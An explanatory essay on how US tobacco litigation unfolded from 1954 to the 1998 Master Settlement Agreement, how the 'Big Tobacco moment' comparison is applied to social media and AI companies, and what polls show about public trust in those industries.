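# The backlash against technology companies, the tobacco comparison, and AI regulation

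## The tobacco industry's legal defeat and its use as a comparison

A "Big Tobacco moment" is the point at which an industry that had long avoided liability starts losing in court and has to pay and change its conduct. The name comes from the large US cigarette makers, which for four decades paid nothing to the smokers who sued them, then settled with all fifty US states in 1997 and 1998. Politicians, lawyers and journalists now apply the phrase to technology companies, above all to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The comparison may also extend to companies that build AI systems, which face lawsuits and proposed laws of their own. Its usefulness depends on what happened to the cigarette makers, and short accounts of that history usually leave out the forty years in which smokers lost.

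### Why smokers lost

American smokers began suing in 1954, after scientific papers and magazine articles linked cigarettes to lung cancer. *Regulatory Efforts*, a chapter in the US Surgeon General's 2000 report, cites a count of 808 suits between 1954 and 1984, none of which brought any money to smokers or their lawyers. *Regulating Tobacco Through Litigation* (Luff, 2015) puts the total up to the early 1990s at 813, of which 23 went to trial. The two counts are unlikely to both be exact, because lawyers filed a new round of cases in the 1980s, but both sources report no payout.

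Luff reports that juries in the early cases generally accepted that smoking causes cancer and that it had caused the particular smoker's cancer. The claims failed mostly because of the law on dangerous products as judges then understood it. Smokers argued that the companies were negligent because they knew enough about the danger to have done something about it, but the smokers had no evidence of what the companies knew. They also argued breach of implied warranty, the unspoken promise that goods are fit for use. Judges replied that a manufacturer did not have to insure its customers against dangers nobody could foresee, and that a cigarette with no foreign matter in it, made like every other cigarette, had no defect. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics whose summaries of the law carry great weight in court, adopted much the same view, stating that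 good tobacco was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might do harm. Luff credits that statement with stifling tobacco suits for twenty years.

Congress, meanwhile, had required a health warning on cigarette packets from 1966. The warning turned out to help the companies in court, because smokers could hardly claim they hadn't been warned.

A second round of suits began in 1983, brought by lawyers encouraged by their victories over asbestos manufacturers. The law had moved in their favour. Courts now often applied strict liability, which makes a manufacturer answer for a dangerous product without proof of carelessness, and they had begun to divide blame between the parties instead of rejecting any claim in which the victim was partly at fault. The companies argued that smokers knew the risks, and so had accepted the danger ("assumption of risk") and helped to cause their own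 illness ("contributory negligence"). In public, the industry was still denying that these risks existed. The Surgeon General calls this position paradoxical but notes that it worked very well, because jurors tended to blame the smoker. When plaintiffs' lawyers answered that nicotine is addictive, the defence pointed to the large number of people who had quit. Defence lawyers also investigated plaintiffs' private lives before trial and told the jury about anything that looked reckless or immoral.

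The tobacco companies also won by outspending their opponents. They contested every claim, however small, and appealed when they lost. Personal injury lawyers estimate that more than nine in ten accident claims are settled. But according to research that Luff cites, the tobacco industry never offered to settle a claim in more than 35 years. Its managers feared that paying one claimant would attract many more. The smokers' lawyers mostly ran small practices and earned a fee only if they won, so they had to pay for every extra deposition and motion themselves. J. Michael Jordan, who defended the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds in the 1980s, borrowed from General Patton in a memo to colleagues, writing that they had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money.

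Cigarette companies used both defences against Rose Cipollone, a smoker who sued in New Jersey in 1983 and died the next year. In 1988 a jury found that the failure to warn her had caused her death, but it held her 80 percent responsible, and under New Jersey law a defendant who bore less than half the fault owed nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because the cigarette maker Liggett had broken an express promise about the safety of its product, but an appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a 1969 federal law blocked claims that the companies' later advertising should have carried stronger warnings. Lawyers call this preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws or state lawsuits on the same subject. The Court left other claims open, including fraud, conspiracy and defective design.

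By then the family's lawyers had spent about $650,000 in cash and about $2.9 million worth of working time, according to the Surgeon General. *Time* magazine had already put the industry's bill at $75 million or more in 1988. The lawyers withdrew five months after the Supreme Court's ruling.

Most observers thought this was the end. Two leading scholars of the subject, Robert Rabin and Gary Schwartz, concluded in 1993 that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, had no major role in smoking policy. Mississippi sued the following year, which suggests caution in forecasting how a line of lawsuits will end.

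### Mississippi's suit

In the Cipollone case, the plaintiff's lawyers had obtained company papers through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. In February 1994 David Kessler, head of the Food and Drug Administration, relied mainly on one of those papers when he wrote that his agency had mounting evidence that cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels to satisfy addiction. That spring there were leaks from inside the industry and a televised hearing at which the tobacco chief executives testified under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Plaintiffs' lawyers who had thought the industry was unbeatable began to reconsider.

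On 23 May 1994 Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, sued the tobacco industry to recover money the state had spent treating illnesses due to smoking. A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state, elected in most states, who can sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. Mississippi had a legal duty to pay for the medical care of people who could not afford it, and it was spending about $100 million a year on these illnesses, partly through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

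He avoided the claims that smokers had lost on. He argued unjust enrichment, meaning that the companies had kept their profits while leaving taxpayers with the costs. He also argued indemnity, the duty of whoever is chiefly responsible for a loss to repay whoever had to cover it. His third claim was public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. He also asked for an order to stop the companies from marketing to children.

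Moore and his co-counsel Mikhail argued in *State Recoupment Actions* (1996) that the smoker's choice was illusory and that Mississippi, which had not smoked, had no choice at all. Theirs is a litigant's partisan account, but the court had already accepted its central point. In February 1995 the judge, William Myers, refused to dismiss the case and struck out the defences of assumption of risk and contributory negligence.

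### Why a state was harder to beat

Once the smoker's choice was no longer at issue, the proof required also changed. A smoker who sued had to show that cigarettes had caused her own cancer, but Moore's team planned to use data on whole populations. They would take a national survey of medical spending, compare smokers with non-smokers while allowing for other habits, and estimate what share of the difference came from smoking. They would then apply that share to Mississippi's actual Medicaid bills. The companies asked to question individual patients and read their medical records, which would have broken one large case into thousands of small ones, the kind they knew how to win. In a later Florida case, the judge refused to let the companies question hundreds of thousands of Medicaid patients and allowed the state to identify them by case number alone.

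The companies also replied that Mississippi should credit them with the taxes cigarettes brought in and the money it saved on elderly care when smokers died early. Moore and Mikhail called the argument ghoulish. It makes some sense as accounting, since a state that sues for its costs can be asked about its net costs. But the argument only works if smoking kills people, which the companies were still denying.

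Outspending the plaintiff no longer worked so well either. Eleven private law firms took part in Mississippi's case, and private lawyers financed it on the understanding that they would get nothing unless they won. Luff points out that some of the lawyers who took up the states' cases had made their money suing asbestos companies. A claim for a whole state's medical bills was big enough to justify the risk. With a state as plaintiff, there was also no chance of the plaintiff dying before the case ended. Moore had filed in a court of equity, where a judge sits without a jury, so the companies could not present a plaintiff's bad habits to jurors.

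The states' legal position was stronger than the smokers' had been, but it was still not safe in 1996. Mississippi's governor, Kirk Fordice, filed papers in support of the companies, which argued that Moore could not sue over Medicaid spending without the governor's approval. In West Virginia, a judge threw out eight of the state's ten claims because the attorney general had no power to bring them. Florida's legislature passed a law in 1994 that barred the assumption-of-risk defence and allowed statistical proof, then considered repealing it. The state's supreme court upheld the law by four votes to three, and the trial judge later dismissed 15 of the state's 18 counts.

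### From one state to fifty

Other states still joined. Minnesota sued in 1994 with its largest private health insurer, relying on consumer fraud and antitrust law. Texas sued in federal court, invoking an anti-racketeering law. According to the Surgeon General, 41 states had filed suits by 1997.

The tobacco industry's policy of never settling could deter claimants only while every company kept to it, and Liggett, the smallest domestic cigarette maker, broke with it. By the spring of 1996, Liggett had agreed to pay several states an initial sum in cash and a share of its pretax income for some years. In March 1997 it went much further, admitting that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had targeted minors, and giving incriminating documents to the attorneys general.

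The larger companies then tried to end the litigation nationwide through a deal announced in June 1997, which needed an act of Congress and failed in the Senate a year later. While Congress debated the deal, the companies settled with the states whose cases were most pressing. Mississippi agreed in July 1997 to at least $3.3 billion over 25 years, Florida that August to at least $11 billion, and Texas in January 1998 to at least $14.5 billion. Minnesota held out through a three-month trial and settled in May 1998, during closing arguments, for about $6.1 billion. A clause in Mississippi's agreement, little noticed at the time, entitled it to any better terms a later state might win. Florida and Texas secured similar clauses, so the terms Minnesota won by holding out raised the payments to all three.

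On 23 November 1998 the four largest manufacturers, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the remaining 46 states. Luff puts the estimated cost at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years, with further payments for as long as the companies sell cigarettes.

None of the four states that settled separately had obtained a verdict, and the 1998 agreement ended the other states' claims before any final ruling on them, so nobody knows whether the states' theory would have survived a full trial and appeals. The "moment" also took decades to arrive. People had already been suing cigarette makers for ten years when the Surgeon General first reported on smoking and health in 1964. According to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to the Surgeon General's 2014 report, it took another thirty years for the suits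 to have a deep effect on tobacco control.

### How the comparison reached technology

In January 2018 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said that governments should regulate Facebook the way they had regulated cigarettes. He considered both addictive and bad for their users. His comparison was about the products, and he did not predict a wave of lawsuits.

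Senators gave the comparison a different meaning in the autumn of 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed the company's internal research. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had sued the cigarette companies in the 1990s as his state's attorney general, recalled how the tobacco files had become public and said that the technology companies now faced the same moment of truth. His wording is close to the present form of the phrase, but by "moment" he meant one of exposure.

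In February 2026, with trials under way in Los Angeles and New Mexico, *Big tech's tobacco or opioid moment?* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the trials reminded experts of the cases against cigarette and opioid companies, and that the plaintiffs hoped for similar results. The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, tried first to help the parties to many similar lawsuits judge what the rest are worth. On 25 March the jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young user with products designed to be addictive, and awarded the 20-year-old plaintiff $6 million. The same week a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading teenagers about their safety from sexual exploitation. After these verdicts, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts took up the tobacco comparison. The Los Angeles verdict threatened to put the companies in the same category as cigarette and opioid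 makers, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026). On 26 August Meta announced a settlement with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

These cases have moved faster than the tobacco litigation did. TikTok and Snap, two other defendants in Los Angeles, settled with the plaintiff before the trial began, while no cigarette maker settled with a smoker in the first four decades of tobacco suits. Thousands of suits have been filed against the technology companies, and the plaintiff won the first to reach a jury.

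### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that technology companies face a "Big Tobacco moment" may mean that the companies' products do similar harm, that the companies have behaved similarly, or that courts and legislatures will eventually treat them similarly. Speakers switch between these claims, often within a sentence, but each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim of similar harm is a medical one. Jayne Conroy, a lawyer for school districts suing the platforms who also worked on the opioid cases, told Ortutay that the science of social media addiction is not very different from that of opioid or heroin addiction. Some researchers doubt that "addiction" is the right word for heavy use of social media, and the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not list social media addiction as a disorder. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in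 Los Angeles that existing research has not proved that social media causes mental health harms. Both sides tend to overlook that proof of harm was not enough to win the early tobacco cases. Juries mostly believed that cigarettes caused cancer, but the smokers still lost.

The claim of similar conduct concerns what managers knew and how they acted on it. Conroy makes this claim too, saying the companies knew the risks and put advertising revenue ahead of children's safety. Meta's lawyer in New Mexico answered by listing the company's efforts to remove harmful content and its warnings that some still gets through. The conduct claim can be true even if the medical one is false, since a company can conceal a modest harm or do great damage without hiding anything. In 1994, lawyers returned to the tobacco cases far more because of new evidence about conduct than because of new evidence about cancer.

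The prediction of a similar outcome rests on a single precedent. Whether it comes true depends on things that have little to do with how harmful a product is, such as who sues, under which law and with whose money. Technology companies have protections that cigarette makers lacked, chiefly Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The Los Angeles plaintiff got around it by attacking the products' design rather than their content, and Meta and Google said they would appeal. Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Bloomberg that her case was probably exceptionally strong, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had thousands to choose from when they picked which to try first. He also thought $6 million was a small sum for companies worth trillions between them. However, the plaintiffs now include school districts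 and states, and it was states that broke the cigarette makers' resistance.

The tobacco industry lost its perfect record in court after 1998, but its companies were still in business fifteen years later. In one group of Florida smokers' suits, HHS counts 105 verdicts between 2009 and 2013, of which 71 went to the smokers. The companies were still fighting each case and winning about a third of them. People who base forecasts on the tobacco precedent often talk as though the industry collapsed. But a company can keep its customers despite losing lawsuits, and if it does lose customers, it can maintain its profits by charging the rest more. Whether the industry collapsed therefore depends on what happened to its sales, prices and profits after the 1998 settlement.

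## Public trust in tobacco, technology and AI companies

People who predict a Big Tobacco moment for technology companies often cite opinion polls. They reason that if most people distrust an industry, juries and legislators will eventually act on that distrust. The tobacco polls only partly support this reasoning. Americans had a very low opinion of cigarette makers before the companies paid anything, but they kept blaming smokers for their own illnesses after the companies had settled with every state.

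### Cigarette makers before and after the settlements

In 1997 the polling firm Harris began asking Americans whether various industries did a good or a bad job of serving their consumers. It ran that year's survey from 19 to 23 February, five months before Mississippi's tobacco settlement. Tobacco was the only industry to get more bad marks than good, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Makers Get Poor Marks in Survey*. In 1999, the year after the Master Settlement Agreement, 31 percent said tobacco companies did a good job and 64 percent said they did a bad one, California Healthline's *HMOs Bring Up the Rear in Poll* reported. MrWeb gave figures of 30 and 62 percent for 2003. By 2009 tobacco's score had improved a little, but it still ranked last, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Opinions of Car Makers, Brokerages, Banks, Health Insurers Fall* (2009).

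Pollsters who asked more directly about the companies got much the same answer. In an October 1997 survey of 1,214 adults for NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal*, 64 percent had negative feelings toward tobacco companies, including 46 percent who felt "very negative", and 13 percent had positive feelings, according to *Tobacco Issues* (Coleman 1998), a collection of polls for members of Congress. In a September 2000 poll for Harvard and the Kaiser Family Foundation, 71 percent viewed the companies unfavourably and 23 percent favourably, according to Gallup's *Tobacco Smoking*, a review of half a century of polling on the subject.

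The companies' reputation was therefore poor before the settlements, and the settlements barely changed it. It is harder to establish whether the leaks and hearings of 1994 had ruined it, because Harris didn't start asking until three years later. *‘Public enemy no. 1’*, a study of the industry's donations to AIDS groups, attributes severe damage to the companies' reputations to research and reporting based on the internal documents. In a poll taken just after Liggett's admissions of March 1997, 69 percent of Americans believed that tobacco companies deliberately marketed to children, up from 54 percent in June 1996, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *First Poll Since Liggett Settlement Shows Anger at Tobacco Industry Skyrocketing* (1997). The campaign commissioned the poll and had an interest in the result, and two readings nine months apart can't isolate the effect of Liggett's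 admissions. Still, they suggest that disclosure hurt the companies' reputation more than paying settlements did.

In 1999 Philip Morris launched an advertising programme about its charitable work to try to regain the public's trust. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* describes the programme using the company's confidential papers. Harris's ratings for the tobacco industry as a whole did not rise over the next few years.

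None of this made the public sympathetic to smokers who sued. In a 1989 Gallup poll, 16 percent said tobacco companies should be held responsible for smokers' health problems and 79 percent said they should not. More than a decade later, Gallup asked who was to blame for those problems, and 29 percent chose the cigarette makers while 62 percent chose the smokers. Part of the rise from 16 to 29 percent may come from the different wording. In a 1999 ABC News poll, 60 percent said the companies should not pay damages to people with smoking-related diseases. Jurors come from this same public, which helps explain why the defence that smokers knew the risks worked for so long.

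Support for regulating tobacco depended heavily on how pollsters worded the question. In 1996, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to regulate cigarettes as it did medicines, Gallup asked people to choose between new regulation and leaving tobacco on sale as it was, and only 38 percent chose regulation. Two years later, Gallup asked whether nicotine should be classified as a drug so that the agency already in charge of prescription drugs could regulate it, and 51 percent agreed. In 1999, another firm asked simply whether the FDA should regulate tobacco corporations, and 69 percent said it should. Gallup's explanation is that people tended to favour whatever the question presented as existing practice.

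The public had much less doubt about protecting children. Gallup found that 87 percent favoured severe restrictions on advertising and selling cigarettes to minors, though in 1994 only 11 percent wanted to make smoking illegal altogether.

### Technology companies on the same scale

Harris also asked the public whether computer companies did a good job of serving consumers. In 1997, 80 percent said hardware companies did and 80 percent said software companies did, according to *Public's Satisfaction With Health Care Industry Decreases*. By 2004, the figures had slipped to 73 percent for hardware and 72 percent for software, compared with 30 percent for tobacco, according to The Holmes Report. In another Harris poll, reported in Convenience Store News' *Oil Cos. Fair Poorly in Consumer Survey*, good ratings for online search engines exceeded bad ones by 77 points.

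Public opinion of technology companies thus had room to drop much more than opinion of cigarette makers did. But these people were mostly judging computer and software companies, and they were judging how well those companies served their customers. Someone can think a company serves its customers well and still think it is dishonest or bad for children.

More recent polls on technology have often asked about its effects. In March 2026 the polling company YouGov found that 83 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy, and 79 percent about its effect on children's development. The concern about children matters more for the social media lawsuits. The view that people should answer for their own choices protected cigarette makers in lawsuits by adult smokers, but it has less force against a plaintiff who began using a product as a child.

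### American opinion on AI

Many surveys have asked Americans about AI, and they mostly agree. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five from 2026, using only surveys that recruited their respondents at random. All five found more negative views than positive ones. The table shows three of them and two other surveys that asked about the pace of AI development. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted one of those two, which is reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The other is from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

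| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Question | Critical answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good in daily life? | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad or good for society? ("extremely" only) | 17% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% | 8% |
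| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 | Advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 63% | 2% |

Some of the differences come from the answer options. Pew's June survey let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did, which left few to call themselves mainly excited. When Pew first asked the question in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. The ratio is now more than five to one. Pew has changed the wording slightly since then, but hardly enough to explain a shift that large.

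Both Democrats and Republicans are concerned about AI, though Democrats are now more worried. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent.

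Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, is the closest measure of trust in the companies themselves. In it, 24 percent of adults said they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Seventy-four percent had little or none, including 45 percent who had none.

Opinion of AI is friendlier in much of the world than in the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common overall, and that the same people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited, and people in Europe and North America more likely to be nervous. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported a Gallup survey of 37 countries that found more positive feeling than negative in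 34. American opinion matters most for American juries, but a company that loses favour in the United States may be gaining it elsewhere.

### Trust, worry and support for a law

Quinnipiac found that 24 percent of Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, and 23 percent had a favourable view of tobacco companies in 2000. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Quinnipiac asked about the leaders rather than the companies, and many people say they distrust the executives of firms whose products they like.

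Worry about a product is different again, and it is even more sensitive to wording. In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned. In March, YouGov had asked about concern that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and 41 percent were concerned. YouGov's question covered every technology, which should have made it easier to agree with. In an early summer poll for the magazine *The Argument*, 27 percent said extinction because of AI was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Some of the gap may reflect news about rogue AI agents before the September poll, but most of it probably comes from asking whether something could happen rather than whether it will.

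Gallup's polls on the health risks of tobacco asked a more definite question, whether smoking was a cause of lung cancer, which has a correct answer. The share who said yes rose from 41 percent in 1954 to 92 percent in 1999. It had already passed 80 percent by 1981, when smokers were still losing lawsuits against tobacco companies.

AI companies appear to face more public support for regulation than cigarette makers did. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Support for FDA regulation of tobacco did not come near that level on any question in Gallup's review. One likely reason is that tobacco rules conflicted with the belief that adults may take their own risks. That argument is weaker for AI because people who fear it can't escape the danger by not using it.

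The 86 percent would probably shrink if a question described a particular law and the arguments against it. Support also splits when pollsters ask who should be in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development of AI, but 28 percent wanted the technology industry itself to oversee it, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress.

### Distrust and continued use

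A company can keep its customers even when it is widely distrusted. About a quarter of American adults smoked in 1989, and 24 percent still did in July 2002, despite what had come out about the tobacco companies in between. But in Gallup's polling from around 2002, 79 percent of smokers said they would like to quit, about three-quarters called themselves addicted, and only 12 percent said they would start smoking if they could make the choice again.

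People are using AI more while thinking less of it. Pew found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, although it had changed the question. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who had never used AI fell from 51 to 38 percent. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Among adults under 30, two-thirds use chatbots and nearly half expect AI to be bad for society.

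Addiction explains much of this pattern for cigarettes, but there are simpler explanations for AI. A student may find a chatbot useful for an essay and also expect AI to take the job she is studying for. Giving up the chatbot would not make that job any safer. A social media user may stay on a platform she dislikes because leaving would mean losing contact with the people who stay. The plaintiffs in the 2026 trials would add that the platforms are designed to be hard to quit.

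So a company's customer numbers are poor evidence that the public trusts it, and falling trust doesn't reliably predict its future sales. A full backlash is a lasting turn of public opinion that shows up in lawsuits, legislation or lost customers. Public opinion has turned against AI companies, but this has not yet driven users away.

### How high voters rank the issue

Politicians respond less to what voters think about an issue than to whether it will change their vote. Political scientists call how high voters rank an issue its salience. AI's salience is low compared with how much voters worry about it. *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought human extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

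Dislike of the tobacco companies likewise did not become support for the 1998 national tobacco bill. That April, as the Senate prepared to debate it, 63 percent of people polled said it would make little difference to their vote if their member of Congress opposed such legislation. The public split on the bill itself, with 47 percent for and 46 percent against, and 70 percent thought its supporters mainly wanted the tax revenue. The bill failed in the Senate that June.

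Eleven years later, overwhelming majorities in both chambers of Congress passed a law giving the federal government more power over the making and marketing of tobacco. But in Gallup's *Majority Disapproves of New Law Regulating Tobacco*, based on interviews with 1,011 adults in June 2009, 52 percent disapproved of the law and 46 percent approved. Congress had failed to act when public opinion was evenly divided, then acted when it was slightly hostile. When few people base their vote on an issue, legislators can go either way, so public opinion is a weak guide to what they will do.

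AI may have become more important to voters as the November 2026 midterm elections approached. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, had become prominent in major races by early October. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents said they would support a data centre in their area, but only 12 percent would if it added $50 a month to energy bills. More people named electricity costs as their main concern than named job losses.

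A candidate can win votes by opposing a data centre without having any view on whether AI companies should be liable for harm. AI was prominent in campaigns, but that doesn't show where it ranked among the issues people voted on, so its effect on the results remains uncertain. Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

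### Why weak dislike can still matter

A sceptic could argue from this evidence that widespread but weak dislike changes little, because people tell pollsters they are worried but keep using the product and vote on other issues. Tobacco companies operated for years despite such opinions.

Some officials, however, do not need voters to care very much. A legislator has to assemble a majority, often against well-funded opposition, whereas a state attorney general can decide to sue and mainly needs to know that suing will not be unpopular. In 1997, 64 percent of Americans said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate closely associated with tobacco companies, so an elected attorney general took little political risk in suing them.

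That licence did not depend on public agreement with the legal claim. In July 1997, when Mississippi settled, states were winning billions of dollars by arguing that tobacco companies should have to refund them for treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. In a poll that month, only 41 percent agreed and 54 percent disagreed, most of them strongly. When the federal Justice Department sued for its own health costs in 1999, Gallup found that 51 percent sided with the department and 42 percent with the companies. The questions differed, but it is quite possible that the settlements made the argument respectable and that public opinion shifted as a result.

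Jurors are a less certain route, since they must decide who is responsible for a particular injury. The tobacco polls show that people can detest a company and still blame the person who used its product. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Jurors who think this way may likewise blame whoever misused the system rather than the AI company.

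Widespread worry about a product can help its manufacturer in court. In a 1997 Florida case over the lung cancer of Dana Raulerson, who had started smoking in 1961, the judge told jurors that a manufacturer need not warn of risks that average consumers already know. This made old Gallup surveys relevant, because only half of Americans in 1960 believed that smoking caused lung cancer. Polls may be less helpful to a future plaintiff suing an AI company. If a court applied the same rule, the company could cite years of surveys as evidence that the public knew AI was risky, though general unease is very different from knowing about the specific danger that injured someone.

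## Internal documents and the question of concealment

For decades cigarette makers won cases by arguing that smokers knew the risks. That defence became much harder once plaintiffs' lawyers could show jurors what the companies had known and what they were telling smokers at the time. Lawyers suing technology companies are now trying to do the same.

### From a document to a judgment

To prove fraud, a plaintiff must show that a company deceived people about a product's danger, not just that it knew of the danger. She needs evidence of what the company knew, which usually comes from a leak or from discovery. Her lawyers then look for a public statement by the company on the same subject and argue that the difference between the two misled customers. They must also show that whoever made the statement knew it was untrue, which is hard because a large company's researchers know many things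 that its executives may not.

*United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), in which a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld most of a fraud ruling against the cigarette makers, explains how a court can infer intent to deceive from a company's internal documents. The judges doubted that a company could commit fraud through "collective intent", where one employee knows the truth and another innocently says the opposite. Some particular person had to intend the deception. But a court could infer that intent from a pattern in which company research reached a conclusion, staff accepted it in their memos, and a chief executive or other senior officer then publicly denied it, even if the memos had not gone to that executive. Reckless disregard by the executive for whether the statement was true was also enough.

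The tobacco companies argued that nobody would have believed their denials, since the public knew that smoking was dangerous. The court answered that the subject only had to matter to a reasonable buyer. On secondhand smoke, the companies said that scientists had not yet agreed, and the court replied that the question was what the companies themselves knew. It added that a partly true statement can be fraudulent if the speaker means it to mislead.

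The same evidence can increase what a company pays. Punitive damages punish the defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, and courts allow larger ones for worse conduct. The Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Yet Guardino and Daynard, who defend large awards against tobacco companies, describe a case in which a state appeals court allowed an award of almost 97 times the compensation because it found Philip Morris's conduct particularly reprehensible.

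### What the cigarette makers told the public

In 1953 the presidents of the main cigarette companies met to plan a response to the cancer research and jointly hired a public relations firm. They agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as less risky than a competitor's. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement. It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, an archived document that reprints the text.

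In the 1954 advertisement, the sponsors wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They promised to put people's health above every other consideration in their business, to cooperate with public health authorities, and to pay for research led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". They could still dispute the proof then, because the studies were new. The promises were harder to defend later, because the companies broke them each time they suppressed a research result. The federal government eventually listed the advertisement first among the industry's fraudulent acts, and the trial judge based her finding on its false promises.

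The companies kept to this position for more than forty years. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, described the strategy in a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In private, some staff were blunter. Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote in 1963 that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1982 the Tobacco Institute was still comparing smokers' attachment to cigarettes with other people's to tennis, rock music and hamburgers.

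### Leaks and witnesses

Outsiders couldn't make that comparison until they had the private papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, worked for a Louisville law firm that was sorting Brown & Williamson's documents to prepare for lawsuits. He copied several thousand pages and smuggled them out, and by the spring of 1994 copies had reached Congress, the press and Mike Moore's team in Mississippi. Another set reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who gave it to the university library, as *The move to open* recounts. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers removed and lost.

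Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and in 1995 CBS held back an interview with him because its lawyers feared the company would sue. He testified in Mississippi's case that November, and CBS broadcast the interview the following February. Wigand accused the company's former chief executive of lying to Congress about nicotine.

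A witness like Wigand can describe what managers told one another, which their memos may leave out. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified in the federal case that he had never talked to a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. He also said that executives did not dispute the evidence when they discussed how to respond to it. A Philip Morris lawyer wrote to two of the company's former scientists, Paul Mele and Victor DeNoble, accusing them of breaching their confidentiality agreements and threatening action if they did so again. The judge later counted those letters among the acts that furthered the fraud.

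### Minnesota and the public archive

Williams's papers came from one company. Minnesota's lawsuit opened the files of the others, because its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, insisted that the 1998 settlement make them public. The companies had to place millions of pages in depositories in Minnesota and Guildford, England, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, a study of Japan Tobacco. The Master Settlement Agreement then required them to put the documents online. The university library that had fought for the Brown & Williamson papers now runs an archive of more than 19 million tobacco documents.

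Later plaintiffs could therefore start with evidence that Rose Cipollone's lawyers had spent years and a lot of money trying to get. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* says the released papers helped further lawsuits. Japan Tobacco offers a rough comparison, because it was outside the Master Settlement Agreement and never had to release its internal documents. By May 2008 it had faced only 24 suits, and had never lost a case or paid to settle one. But it also had government support at home and did most of its business outside the United States, so secrecy can explain only part of its record.

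The archive is incomplete because the companies still withhold some papers as legally privileged, and others no longer exist. In 2004 a federal judge fined Philip Morris and its parent company Altria $2.75 million for destroying emails over at least two years, after she had ordered them to preserve their records. *Judge Fines Philip Morris $2.75 Million for E-Mail Destruction In Federal Tobacco* (Corr, 2004) notes that the emails involved eleven employees in some of the company's most senior positions.

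### The racketeering ruling of 2006

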